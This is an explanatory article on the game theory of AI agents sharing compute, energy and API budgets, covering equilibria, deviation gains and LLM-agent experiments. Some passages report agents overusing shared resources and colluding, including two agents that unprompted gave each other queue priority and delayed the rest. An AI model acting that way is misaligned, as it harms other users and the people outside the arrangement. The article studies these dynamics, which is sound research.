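# Game theory of AI agents that share resources: coordination, defection and governance

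## Shared resources and the game theory they require

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result for each party depends on what the others do. Economists have long applied it to fishing grounds, pastures and oil fields that many people exploit at once. The same situation now arises among AI agents, which are systems, usually built on a large language model (LLM), that choose and carry out actions for a person or an organisation. When agents working for different people draw on the same computers, power or budget, they can all end up worse off even if each does its own job well.

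Suppose that four companies share one computing cluster, and that each has an AI agent scheduling its jobs there. Each agent serves its own company and no other. The busier the cluster, the slower every job runs. Write x_i for the number of units that agent i uses and X for the total that all four use. A unit of computing is worth 100 − X to whoever uses it: nearly 100 when the cluster is almost empty, and nothing when total use reaches 100. Agent i's payoff is then

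x_i(100 − X).

If each agent uses 12.5 units, total use is 50 and each earns 12.5 × 50 = 625. If each uses 20 units, total use is 80 and each earns 20 × 20 = 400. All four companies do better at 12.5 units, but agents that each pick the best amount for their own company arrive at 20, even if none of them is malicious or mistaken.

### What makes a resource common-pool

Economists call a resource common-pool when it is hard to keep users out and what one user takes is lost to the others. Groundwater is an example. A published dataset is not common-pool, because any number of agents can read it without using it up. Neither is a server reserved for one company, because it is easy to keep other users out. Excluding users is usually easier in computing than in a fishery, since an operator can revoke an access key or cap an account. A cluster is therefore common-pool only among the users its operator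 has admitted, and only until the operator divides it into private shares.

AI agents already draw on several resources of this type. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes many users' assistants calling one API (an interface through which programs request a service) that accepts a limited number of requests at a time. If too many assistants call it aggressively, the service slows down for everyone. The paper also cites a real case in which crawlers gathering training data for LLMs sent so much traffic to small code-hosting websites that some went down. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, gives the example of a pool of API credits that refills once a day. No agent has a reason to save credits, so the pool runs out early and every task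 stalls, including those of agents that used little.

Stored energy works the same way. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, had four LLM agents play electricity users who share one reserve. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) models a shared budget by having two groups withdraw from one pool, and compares this to a pipeline of agents where one team's spending leaves less for the teams downstream.

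It is harder to say how often agents with different owners meet in this way. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connect their agents to one another. Agents working for different people inside an organisation may instead affect each other through shared documents, calendars and code, even if they never exchange a message.

### Players, best responses and equilibrium

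A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. In the cluster, the players are the four agents, and a strategy is an amount to use. In a game of many rounds, a strategy is a plan for what to do after every possible history of play. The payoff represents what the agent's company wants. Whether a given LLM agent acts on that payoff has to be tested by experiment.

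An agent's *best response* is the strategy with the highest payoff for that agent, given what the others do. If the other three agents use Y units in total, an agent that uses x units gets a payoff of x(100 − Y − x), which is highest at x = (100 − Y)/2. The best response is therefore 31.25 units when the others use 12.5 each (Y = 37.5) and 20 units when they use 20 each (Y = 60).

That last case is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. It is the only one in this game. Rearranging the best-response formula gives x_i = 100 − X. Since 100 − X is the same for every agent, all four must use the same amount x. Then x = 100 − 4x, so x = 20.

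One strategy *dominates* another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other agents do. Using 50 units dominates using any larger amount, because the best response never exceeds 50. But no single amount dominates all the rest, so an agent on this cluster has to estimate how much the other agents will use.

A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. Moving from 20 units each to 12.5 each is a Pareto improvement, since all four payoffs rise from 400 to 625. The *social optimum* is the outcome with the highest total payoff for the agents in the game. Here the total is X(100 − X), which peaks at 2,500 when X is 50, compared with 1,600 at the equilibrium. When the companies choose independently, they therefore get 36 per cent less than the maximum. Any split of the 50 units gives the same total, so a split in which one company gets nothing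 is as socially optimal as an equal one.

Experimenters use almost exactly this game. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026), each of four LLM players extracts between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource. The equilibrium is about 18.4 tokens each and the social optimum about 11.5. Both figures are 92 per cent of those for the cluster, because tokens in this game become worthless at a group total of 92 instead of 100. Tokens still have some value at the equilibrium, so overuse is wasteful but well short of collapse. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes a harsher game, in which a commons of 100 units collapses and leaves every player with nothing once the total harvest passes 70.

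### Three games that look alike

Agents can fail to cooperate because of quite different problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Games in which two players each have two choices are enough to show the differences. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is agent A's payoff and the second is agent B's.

The *prisoner's dilemma* is the game in which defection pays whatever the other player does. Its usual payoffs, which *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* also uses, are these:

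| | B restrains | B overuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A overuses** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A earns 5 by overusing and 3 by restraining. If B overuses, A earns 1 by overusing and 0 by restraining. Overuse is therefore the dominant strategy for A, and likewise for B, so both overuse and earn 1 each, although they would earn 3 each if both restrained. A promise to restrain doesn't change these payoffs, so overuse still earns more. For the agents to restrain, either the payoffs have to change or the game has to continue long enough that overuse now reduces an agent's later payoffs.

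The cluster becomes a four-player prisoner's dilemma if its agents can choose only between 12.5 and 20 units. If the other three use 12.5, an agent earns 850 by using 20 and 625 by using 12.5. If the others use 20, it earns 400 by using 20 and about 344 by using 12.5. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* has a ten-player version. Each player may take up to 10 units from a pool of 100, and whatever remains is tripled and split equally. Taking the maximum is the dominant choice because a player gains 1 from each unit taken and only 0.3 from each unit left, even though a unit left returns 3 to the group. Each player ends with 10 if all ten take the maximum and with 30 if all take nothing. The public goods game has the same incentives, but players cooperate by contributing units instead of leaving them in the pool. In the version that Willis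 and colleagues use, each contributed unit is doubled and shared by the group, so a contributor in a group of four gets back half a unit for each unit given up.

In the *stag hunt*, cooperating is the better choice if the other player cooperates too. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes the traditional story, in which each of two hunters can catch a hare alone, but they must work together to catch a stag, which is worth much more. An example with AI agents would be two that could each store intermediate results in a shared cache, which saves work only if both of them fill it.

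| | B fills the cache | B works alone |
|---|---|---|
| **A fills the cache** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A works alone** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

This game has two equilibria, one in which each agent gets 4 and one in which each gets 3. Neither agent gains by defecting against a partner that cooperates, but either may defect if it doubts that the other will cooperate. With these payoffs, filling the cache is the better choice for A only if it thinks B is more than 75% likely to do the same. A credible announcement can remove that doubt and secure cooperation, which it could not do in the prisoner's dilemma.

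Larger groups often face a mixture of incentives. Willis and colleagues include a "collective risk" game in which a disaster strikes unless at least half the players contribute. In a group of four, an agent gains by contributing if exactly one other agent contributes, and loses by contributing otherwise. The group has to reach the threshold, as in the stag hunt, but each member would prefer to be among those who don't contribute.

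Under *congestion*, by contrast, the best choice is the one that others avoid. Suppose a machine can run one job now and one job later, and two jobs sent to the same slot both fail.

| | B runs now | B runs later |
|---|---|---|
| **A runs now** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **A runs later** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

Either agent can go first, and both arrangements are equilibria, but the table gives no basis for choosing between them. If both agents follow the same rule, they can at best randomise, choosing "now" with probability 3/5 in equilibrium. The jobs then collide 52 per cent of the time, and each agent earns 1.2 on average, compared with 2.5 if they took turns. Greater restraint doesn't help, because the jobs also collide when both agents wait. The agents need something to distinguish them, such as a schedule or a queue number.

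*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) studies congestion among any number of agents, each deciding at every step whether to request one unit of compute, energy or bandwidth from a fixed supply. The outcome is bad if all of them ask at once or if none does. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, gives the example of a hospital ward where monitors, infusion pumps and ventilators from different makers share one wireless channel, and an overload can delay a critical alert. In Johnson's scoring, a device that transmits gains a point if demand stays within capacity and loses one if it does not, while a device that holds back gets the reverse.

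### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI agents by whether the agents have the same objectives and whether their cooperation is wanted. *Miscoordination* is failure among agents that share an objective. *Conflict* is any outcome of a mixed-motive game, where interests partly overlap and partly clash, that is not Pareto-efficient, meaning that at least one agent could do better without any other doing worse. *Collusion* is unwanted cooperation.

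The definition of a shared objective is stricter than everyday usage, because agents must rank all outcomes identically. Two agents that each want the same early slot for themselves have symmetric goals but not identical ones. The definition of conflict is broader than everyday usage, because it doesn't require hostility. Four schedulers at 20 units each are in conflict because all four would be better off at 12.5 each.

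The prisoner's dilemma therefore falls under conflict. The congestion table can fall under either heading, depending on who owns the agents. If one company owns both and cares only about the sum of the payoffs, a collision is miscoordination, and the company can fix it by assigning the slots. If rival companies own them, the same collision is conflict, because each company prefers a different fix. The stag hunt is a borderline case. When two owners' agents both work alone, the owners are strictly in conflict. But Hammond and colleagues allow that miscoordination can also occur where interests mostly coincide, and the fix is the same as for agents with one goal.

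The distinction affects what to expect from more capable models. Hammond and colleagues think miscoordination will tend to fade as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, since an agent has no motive to mislead a partner that wants exactly the same thing. They do not expect the same of conflict or collusion, which may get worse as agents become more skilled at pursuing their objectives.

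The players' payoffs alone cannot show whether they are colluding, because collusion depends on the effect on people outside the game. If x_i is the quantity that a firm sells and 100 − X is the market price, the formula for the cluster becomes a standard model of four competing sellers with no production costs. The "social optimum" of 50 units is now what a cartel would produce. The restraint that served the public on the cluster is price-fixing in this market, since the firms earn more while their customers pay 50 per unit instead of the 20 they would pay under competition.

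### From fisheries to artificial agents

The economic theory of the commons began with fisheries. Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024) recount in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* that the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon surveyed the fisheries of Prince Edward Island in 1951 and found that catches had not grown in years, although the numbers of fishermen and traps had. In the explanation that followed, a newcomer decides whether to fish by looking at the average catch per boat, and ignores the marginal effect of one more boat, which lowers the catch of all the others. Boats keep arriving until the average catch only just covers the cost of fishing, which eliminates the resource's *rent*, the surplus over costs that it could have yielded. Gordon (1954) argued in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* that this applies wherever competing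 individuals exploit a natural resource that they own in common, and named petroleum and hunting as examples.

The same happens with the cluster if more companies can join. With n agents, equilibrium use is 100n/(n + 1), which is 80 units for four agents, 90 for nine and 99 for ninety-nine. The total payoff falls from 1,600 to 900 and then to 99.

Most people know the argument from the biologist Garrett Hardin, whose 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons" imagined herdsmen on an open pasture. Each gains the full value of an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the harm from overgrazing, so each adds another, and the pasture is ruined. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) trace the idea to lectures that William Forster Lloyd gave in the 1830s, which Hardin acknowledged, and to Gordon and the economist Anthony Scott, whom Hardin did not mention. Karpoff (2021) considers the essay influential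 but conceptually flawed. Hardin blamed free choice in a finite world and called for coercion, whereas Gordon had blamed the absence of ownership. Hardin's diagnosis still leads to regulation, and Gordon's to tradable rights.

Hardin later narrowed the claim in an encyclopedia entry, Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons*, which predicts ruin only for an "unmanaged commons". The entry also argues that restraint breaks down when one selfish user gains at the expense of considerate ones, because they notice that they are losing and begin to grab their own share. Reid and colleagues similarly expect a company that configures its agents to spare a shared resource to lose out to companies that do not.

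The word "unmanaged" is a large concession to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who spent decades studying how people run groundwater basins, irrigation systems and forests. Ostrom found that users often govern such resources without a central authority or private ownership, and she drew design principles from the cases that lasted. In laboratory versions of the commons, isolated and anonymous people overused the resource, as the theory predicts. Letting them talk reduced the overuse, which the theory does not predict, because talking doesn't change the payoffs. The assistants that Willis and colleagues describe are anonymous to one another and have no channel for negotiating, so they start from the conditions in which people overused the resource.

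Computer scientists first simulated interacting agents in the 1970s and 1980s, according to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020). From the 1990s they also built systems of agents for practical work such as auctions, disaster response and resource management. Many of these systems gave every agent the same goal. In 1997 Sarit Kraus argued for studying mixed motives as well. Dafoe and colleagues made the same case for modern machine learning, arguing that agents acting for particular people will inherit those people's disagreements. In 2024 Piatti and colleagues published GovSim, a simulated commons in which LLM agents take the place of the herdsmen.

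Developers could build generous agents, even though game theory grew up around self-interested people. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course page *Mixed Motive Settings* accepts this but argues that customers will pay for agents that bargain well and resist exploitation. It adds that developers already have commercial reasons to make agents with a common goal work together, and fewer reasons to solve the mixed-motive case. Users' instructions also matter a great deal. Willis and colleagues note that agents act too fast and too often for anyone to approve each decision, so a user gives a general instruction and the agent works out the rest. An ordinary instruction like "finish my jobs as soon as possible" is enough to put an agent into one of the games above.

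## Measuring the gain from defecting

To design a rule that makes agents limit their use of a shared resource, an analyst needs to know each agent's *deviation gain*, the amount it would add to its own payoff by departing alone from a cooperative arrangement. If no agent can gain this way, the arrangement is a Nash equilibrium and needs no enforcement. Otherwise, the penalty for departing must be at least as large as the gain to cancel it. The analyst can calculate the gain only after modeling the resource as a game.

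### Writing down the game

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists what a model of several agents must specify: the agents, the states of the system, each agent's possible actions and their effects on the state, what each agent observes, who can send messages to whom, and each agent's goals. If the resource starts afresh every round, rather than regrowing from what is left, the model needs only players, actions, payoffs, information and timing.

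The game model should include every action an agent can take that affects the others. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, agents compete for a limited supply of cheap GPU hours, and an agent can pay a fee to guarantee its place in the queue. Two agents sometimes gave each other priority and delayed the rest, although nobody had told them to. An analyst who modelled only the number of hours requested would have missed this.

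The equilibria also depend on whether payoffs can be negative. The cluster's formula, x_i(100 − X), turns negative when total use exceeds 100, as if running a job on an overloaded cluster left an agent worse off than not running it. The lecture notes *Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes* use the same formula with a capacity of 1 instead of 100, but don't let payoffs fall below zero, which adds equilibria in which everyone earns nothing. If four agents each use a third of the capacity, any three of them exhaust it, so the fourth earns zero whatever it does and has no reason to cut back. Under the cluster's formula, it would cut back to reduce its losses.

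Each agent on the cluster knows the formula and chooses without seeing the others' choices. If one agent could instead commit to an amount first and the other three could see it, each of the three would use a quarter of whatever the first agent left. The first agent's payoff from using x units would then be x(100 − x)/4, so it would take 50 units and earn 625. The others would use 12.5 units each and earn about 156 each. When all four choose at once, each earns 400.

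### The deviation gain on the cluster

At the social optimum, each of the four agents uses 12.5 units and earns 625. If one agent defects while the other three stay at 12.5 units (37.5 in total), the defector's payoff from using x units is x(62.5 − x), which is highest at x = 31.25. Total use rises to 68.75, so each unit is worth 31.25. The defector earns 31.25 × 31.25, or about 977, for a deviation gain of about 352. The other three earn 12.5 × 31.25, or about 391 each.

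The table compares this outcome with the optimum and the equilibrium.

| | Units used | Total use | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four at the optimum | 12.5 each | 50 | 625 each |
| One defects | 31.25 by the defector, 12.5 by each other agent | 68.75 | 977 for the defector, 391 for each other agent |
| Nash equilibrium | 20 each | 80 | 400 each |

When one agent defects, those that keep to the arrangement do slightly worse than they would if everyone overused the cluster. Together they lose about 703, exactly twice what the defector gains.

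That ratio is the same for any number of agents, but the gain from deviating grows as agents are added. If n agents share the optimal 50 units equally, the gain is 625(n − 1)²/n².

| Agents | Payoff at the optimum | Deviation gain | Share of the maximum total lost in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,250 | 156 | 11% |
| 4 | 625 | 352 | 36% |
| 9 | 278 | 494 | 64% |
| 99 | 25 | 612 | 96% |

A defector slows down its own jobs as well as everyone else's. In a larger group, its agreed share is smaller, so the slowdown affects fewer of the units it already had. The gain from defecting is an eighth of an agent's cooperative payoff in a group of two, and 24 times its cooperative payoff in a group of 99.

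The gain also depends on how much restraint the agreement requires. If four agents agree on x units each, the gain from deviating is 6.25(20 − x)². An agreement on 15 units instead of 12.5 still gives each agent a payoff of 600, but it cuts the gain from 352 to 156. The looser agreement may therefore be better when enforcement is weak.

Unequal shares make some agents more likely to defect than others. An agent with s of the optimal 50 units gains (25 − s/2)² by defecting, which is 156 for an agent with 25 units and 625 for an agent with none. An equal split therefore minimizes the largest gain from defecting.

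In other games, the gain from defecting follows a different pattern. In the ten-player pool of *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, a player that takes the maximum of 10 units instead of none gains 7, however much the others take. On the cluster, the gain shrinks as the others use more, and it reaches zero when each of them uses 20 units.

Researchers also use the deviation gain to check whether they have found an equilibrium. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use a computer search to find the equilibrium of their energy game, and stop when the best deviation it finds adds no more than about 5 per cent to an agent's payoff. The result is only an approximate equilibrium, because the search may have missed a better deviation. Four agents using 18 units each on the cluster would pass the same test, because the best deviation adds 25 to a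 payoff of 504, which is just under 5 per cent.

### Whose payoff counts

So far each company has been one player. But each agent involves a model that a developer trained, a running copy of that model, and a company that deployed it. The game depends on which of these the analyst treats as the player.

Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Really Playing?*, treat the model's provider as the player. In their theory, each provider chooses the instructions that maximise its own clients' total payoff, and the clients follow them. This makes a difference only when a provider serves both sides of the game. In one example, a provider advises 90 per cent of the players on each side of a prisoner's dilemma, and a second provider advises the rest. The large provider tells its clients to cooperate, because they mostly meet each other. The small one tells its clients to defect, and they get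 an average payoff of −0.4, compared with −2.3 for the large provider's clients.

Similarly, if one provider chose for three of the four agents on the cluster and maximised their combined payoff, the game would have only two players, and each player would use 33.3 units in equilibrium. The provider's three agents would earn about 370 each, and the independent agent about 1,111. Cooperation would still be easier to sustain, because at the optimum the provider would gain only 39 in total across its three agents by deviating. Shaki and colleagues describe a possible future, since developers currently train models mainly to help each user separately.

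If each running copy pursues its own payoff, the effect is the reverse. Suppose one company splits its work between two copies and tells each to maximize its own payoff. Five agents now compete, and each earns about 278 in equilibrium. The company that split its work gets 556, up from 400, at the expense of the other three. A company earns more by splitting in two whatever the others do, but if all four split, each company earns only 247. Choosing how many copies to run is therefore itself a prisoner's dilemma.

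### Choosing an agent as a game

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026), in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, model the choice of which agent to deploy as a game among deployers. A strategy in this *agent design game* is an agent, including its model, prompt and tools. Each deployer's payoff is the value they can expect from the interaction between the chosen agents, minus running costs.

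In their main example, two parties each send an agent to bargain over a contract. Each party can pick a strong, expensive model or a cheap one. Party 2 can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. Stronger models increase the joint surplus, the total value that the two parties divide. The tool increases it only slightly, but shifts bargaining power to Party 2. In the table, Party 1's payoff comes first.

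| | 1: strong | 1: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **2: strong, no tool** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **2: cheap, no tool** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **2: strong, tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **2: cheap, tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

The cheap model is dominant for Party 1, and the cheap model with the tool is dominant for Party 2, so the only equilibrium gives payoffs of (3.90, 3.90). Both parties would do better with strong models and no tool, which would give (3.91, 4.23). From that outcome, Party 1 would gain 0.93 by deviating alone, and Party 2 would gain 0.81. Party 1's strong model adds about 3.45 to the joint surplus and costs 2.40 more than the cheap one, so it makes the two parties better off overall. But Party 1 receives only 1.46 of the extra surplus and pays the whole extra cost.

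The better outcome is a Pareto improvement, but almost all of the improvement goes to Party 2. It also isn't the social optimum, because two cheap models without the tool have the highest total payoff, 8.47, compared with 8.14 for the two strong models and 7.80 in equilibrium. Party 2 prevents that outcome by adding the tool, which raises its own payoff by only 0.05 and lowers Party 1's by 0.72. A party can therefore do a lot of harm by deviating even when it gains little.

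Madmon and Tennenholtz chose these numbers to make a point, but they also build a design game from data. Its payoffs are the average results of bargaining between each pair of 13 models. In the only equilibrium, one side deploys Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although some other combinations would have given the two sides about 30 per cent more in total. Those models are now old, but the method would work with newer ones. An analyst can use it to measure payoffs instead of assuming them, provided that the test bargains resemble the real ones.

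### Whether an instruction defines a payoff

The textbook chapter *Nash Equilibrium* explains that a payoff function represents a player's preferences. A company that tells its agent to "finish my jobs as soon as possible" has expressed a preference for speed, but has not said how much money an hour saved is worth or whether delays to other companies matter. Many payoff functions fit this instruction, and they imply different gains from deviating.

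A more exact prompt removes much of the ambiguity. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes agents built on Google's Gemini Pro that are given the rule for allocating a resource and told to maximise their own profit and ignore future rounds. Apart from small random deviations, these agents play their best responses and converge to the Nash equilibrium.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested less exact instructions by describing 23 sets of priorities in words to three models. Each set combined concern for the agent's own payoff, the other player's payoff, equality and the environment. The models then played three games, and the researchers estimated which weights on these concerns best explained the models' choices, allowing for short-sighted planning and random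 errors.

The models' estimated weights followed the broad priorities in their instructions but did not match the exact weights. The correlation between intended and estimated weights was between 0.87 and 0.92, depending on the game. Instructions meant to put a weight of one third on money produced an average estimate of 0.47, and those meant to put one half on it produced 0.48. When models were told to care only about the environment, its estimated weight was 0.99 in a game about avoiding a collective loss but only 0.42 in the common-pool game. Part of the gap may come from the estimation, since two different motives can lead to the same choice in a game.

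When the models had no instructions about priorities, asking them directly through simple choice tasks suggested that they valued the other player's money about as much as their own, but in the games they put nearly all the weight on their own. An analyst who relied on the choice tasks would have been misled about defection on the cluster. The others there lose twice what a defector gains, so an agent with the preferences from the choice tasks would not want to defect at all, while one with the preferences from the games would. Abels and colleagues used short games against scripted partners whose rules the models knew, so the estimates may not hold against agents that adapt.

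### Why an incentive is not a forecast

A positive deviation gain means an agent could do better by defecting, if the analyst has the payoffs right and the others keep to the arrangement. Whether the agent defects also depends on what it expects the others to do and whether it acts on its payoffs.

Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, had four agents play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen. In 12 of their scenarios, the payoffs favoured an outcome in which the industrialist pollutes and nobody resists. When the agents had descriptions of their roles and motives, they almost never reached that outcome, even if they also had the full payoff table. Two Qwen models given the table but no descriptions reached it 65 to 90 per cent of the time.

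The role descriptions may have given the agents other goals, in which case the table no longer showed their real payoffs. That cannot be the full explanation, because the Llama and Mistral models failed to reach the outcome even without the descriptions. All four models were small, and larger ones may follow a payoff table more closely.

The wording of a single sentence can affect a model's choice more than the payoffs do. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) asked seven models to make one choice in the four-player token game described earlier, with or without a pre-filled amount. The equilibrium in this game is about 18 tokens each. With 18 filled in, Llama 3.3 kept it with a probability of 99 per cent if the prompt described the value as pre-selected but changeable. The probability fell to zero if the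 prompt invited the model to select whatever number it preferred. The payoffs, and therefore the deviation gain, were the same under both wordings.

The models also did not favour the equilibrium when no default was filled in. Among the six amounts that Montero-Porras and colleagues tested as defaults, 0 was the most likely choice for four models and 30, the maximum, was the most likely for the other three. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so the results are weak evidence about agents that calculate before they act.

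## Predicting what other agents will do

An agent on the cluster must forecast how much the other three will use before choosing its own amount. Its payoff falls linearly as their use rises, so only the total it expects from them matters. If it expects Y units, its best response is (100 − Y)/2. The table shows the best response under three beliefs, and what each agent would earn if all four held that belief and acted on it.

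| Belief about each of the other agents | Best choice | Payoff if all four believe it |
|---|---|---|
| It will restrain itself and use 12.5 units | 31.25 | −781 |
| It will play the equilibrium and use 20 units | 20 | 400 |
| It will use exactly what this agent uses | 12.5 | 625 |

If all four agents count on the others' restraint, they use 125 units between them, so the first belief turns out to be false. The other two beliefs come true when everyone holds them. Whether an agent should use 20 units or 12.5 depends on whether it may treat its own choice as evidence of what the others will choose.

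### Standard models of another agent

The simplest forecast is that every agent plays the Nash equilibrium. This requires no data about the other agents, but it assumes that they know the payoffs, calculate correctly and expect the same of everyone else. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* compared 25 models and found that they scored similarly on coordination and depth of strategic reasoning. However, their cooperation rates in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent, too widely for a single forecast to fit all LLM agents. Knowing who made the model helps in some cases. Anthropic's models cooperated 69 to 72 per cent of the time, but Google's ranged from 8 to 57 per cent.

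*Level-k* models allow agents to differ in how many steps ahead they reason. A level-0 agent follows a simple habit, a level-1 agent best-responds to level-0 agents, a level-2 agent best-responds to level-1 agents, and so on. Economists devised these models because people in experiments often think only a step or two ahead. Suppose a level-0 agent on the cluster uses 12.5 units. A level-1 agent then uses 31.25, a level-2 agent 3.1, a level-3 agent 45.3 and a level-4 agent nothing. Higher levels alternate between 50 and 0. Up to level 3, each amount is 1.5 times as far from the equilibrium as the one before. With two agents, the same steps would converge to the equilibrium. With four, thinking further ahead doesn't improve the forecast unless the agent knows how many steps the others take.

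*Quantal response* models allow for mistakes. Better actions are likelier, but not certain, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. In the usual form, the probability that an agent chooses action a is

P(a) = e^(λu(a)) / Σ_b e^(λu(b)),

where u(a) is the payoff it expects from a, and the sum runs over every available action b. The number λ measures how sensitive the agent is to payoffs. At λ = 0 it chooses at random, and as λ grows it approaches a best response.

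Suppose agents in the cluster can use only 12.5 or 20 units, and λ is 0.01. If the other three use 12.5, an agent gains 225 by overusing, and the formula gives overuse a probability of 90 per cent. If the others use 20, the gain is only 56, and the probability falls to 64 per cent. When all four agents respond this way and forecast one another correctly, each overuses 73 per cent of the time. An agent that expected this of the other three, and could choose any amount, would use 23 units instead of 20.

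Agents may also differ in ways that others cannot see. Game theorists call each possibility a *type*, and an agent can keep a probability for each type and revise it by Bayes' rule. Suppose that a restrained agent uses 12.5 units in 90 per cent of rounds and 20 in the rest, while a competitive agent uses 20 in 80 per cent of rounds and 12.5 in the rest. An observer starts out 70 per cent confident that a certain agent is restrained, and then sees it use 20 units. The new probability that it is restrained is

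(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.07 / 0.31 ≈ 0.23.

If the observer sees all three of the other agents do this, its best response is to take 24.0 units instead of 27.8.

### Learning from observed play

Agents can learn from play by repeating this update every round. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and respond optimally to them end up close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, if their initial beliefs give some weight to what the others are really doing (recounted in Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*). Theorists call this condition a *grain of truth*.

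That condition is hard to meet. If agent A adds agent B's strategy to the list of strategies it considers possible, A's best plan may change. B then has to add A's new plan to its own list, which may change B's plan, and so on without end.

Past play is also a poor guide when other agents are learning. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that developers mostly train and test AI systems against data that doesn't react, whereas other agents adapt once a system is in use. The more a system exploits a pattern in other agents' behavior, the more reason they have to change it. If all four schedulers learned from last month's logs that the cluster is empty at night, they would all move their jobs to that time, and it would no longer be empty.

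Some researchers train agents to anticipate each other's learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) object that such methods usually build in fixed, often inconsistent assumptions about how the other agents learn. They propose that an agent instead infer what its partner is like during the interaction.

Accidents make it harder to infer an agent's intentions from its actions. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) models agents whose actions sometimes differ from what they intended. An agent that mistakes an accident for hostility may retaliate and end the cooperation. Cooperation can recover if the agent is curious enough to test whether its partner will reciprocate. But at a noise level of 0.15, neither testing nor planning further ahead is enough to sustain cooperation.

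### One's own choice as evidence

If all four schedulers run on the same model with similar prompts, reasoning that persuades one will probably persuade the rest. The agent's assumption so far, that the others' choices are independent of its own, is then doubtful. If the others match its choice exactly, an agent that uses x units earns x(100 − 4x), which is highest at x = 12.5. This is the social optimum, and the agent reaches it even if it cares only about its own payoff.

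Agents are rarely exact copies, so *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* defines an equilibrium for partial similarity. Suppose all agents follow the same strategy and one of them considers switching. It assumes that each of the others will make the same switch with probability b, and otherwise stay put. If no switch looks profitable on that assumption, the strategy is a *b-similarity equilibrium*. On the cluster, each agent then uses

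100/(5 + 3b)

units, which is 20 when b is 0 and 12.5 when b is 1. Even moderate similarity helps a lot. At b = 0.5, each agent uses 15.4 units and earns 592, which is 85 per cent of the way from the Nash payoff to the optimum.

This reasoning follows *evidential decision theory*, in which an agent picks the action that would give it the most reason to expect a good outcome. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the action causes. The two theories disagree in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where an agent plays against its own copy. An evidential reasoner cooperates because its cooperation is evidence that the copy will too, while a causal reasoner defects because its choice doesn't affect the copy's.

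The philosopher David Lewis defended the causal view in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that the player would turn down an extra thousand. Taking the thousand leaves the player a thousand better off whatever the box holds, yet players who turn it down tend to end up richer. Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is the same puzzle, with the other prisoner as the predictor, and that defecting is rational. He added that a predictor little better than chance is enough to create the puzzle, just as any b above zero lowers use on the cluster.

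In the cluster example, a causal theorist objects that one scheduler's choice cannot change how much the other three use, so if they restrain themselves, it still gains 352 by defecting. An evidential theorist replies that four copies always use the same amount, so one never defects while the others hold back. The gain is therefore not available, and copies that reason causally end up with 400 each. A causal theorist can accept all of this and still deny that it gives any one agent a reason to hold back.

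Philosophers have not settled the argument, but it matters less to a developer. If one developer's model runs all four schedulers, training that model affects all four choices. If the developer wants the highest total payoff, both theories then favour training the model to use 12.5 units. A company that configures only its own agent has no such effect on the others.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues build similarity between agents into each agent's beliefs. Their *embedded* agents predict their own actions along with everyone else's, so each agent treats its own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. In an *embedded equilibrium*, each agent plays its best strategy given these similarities.

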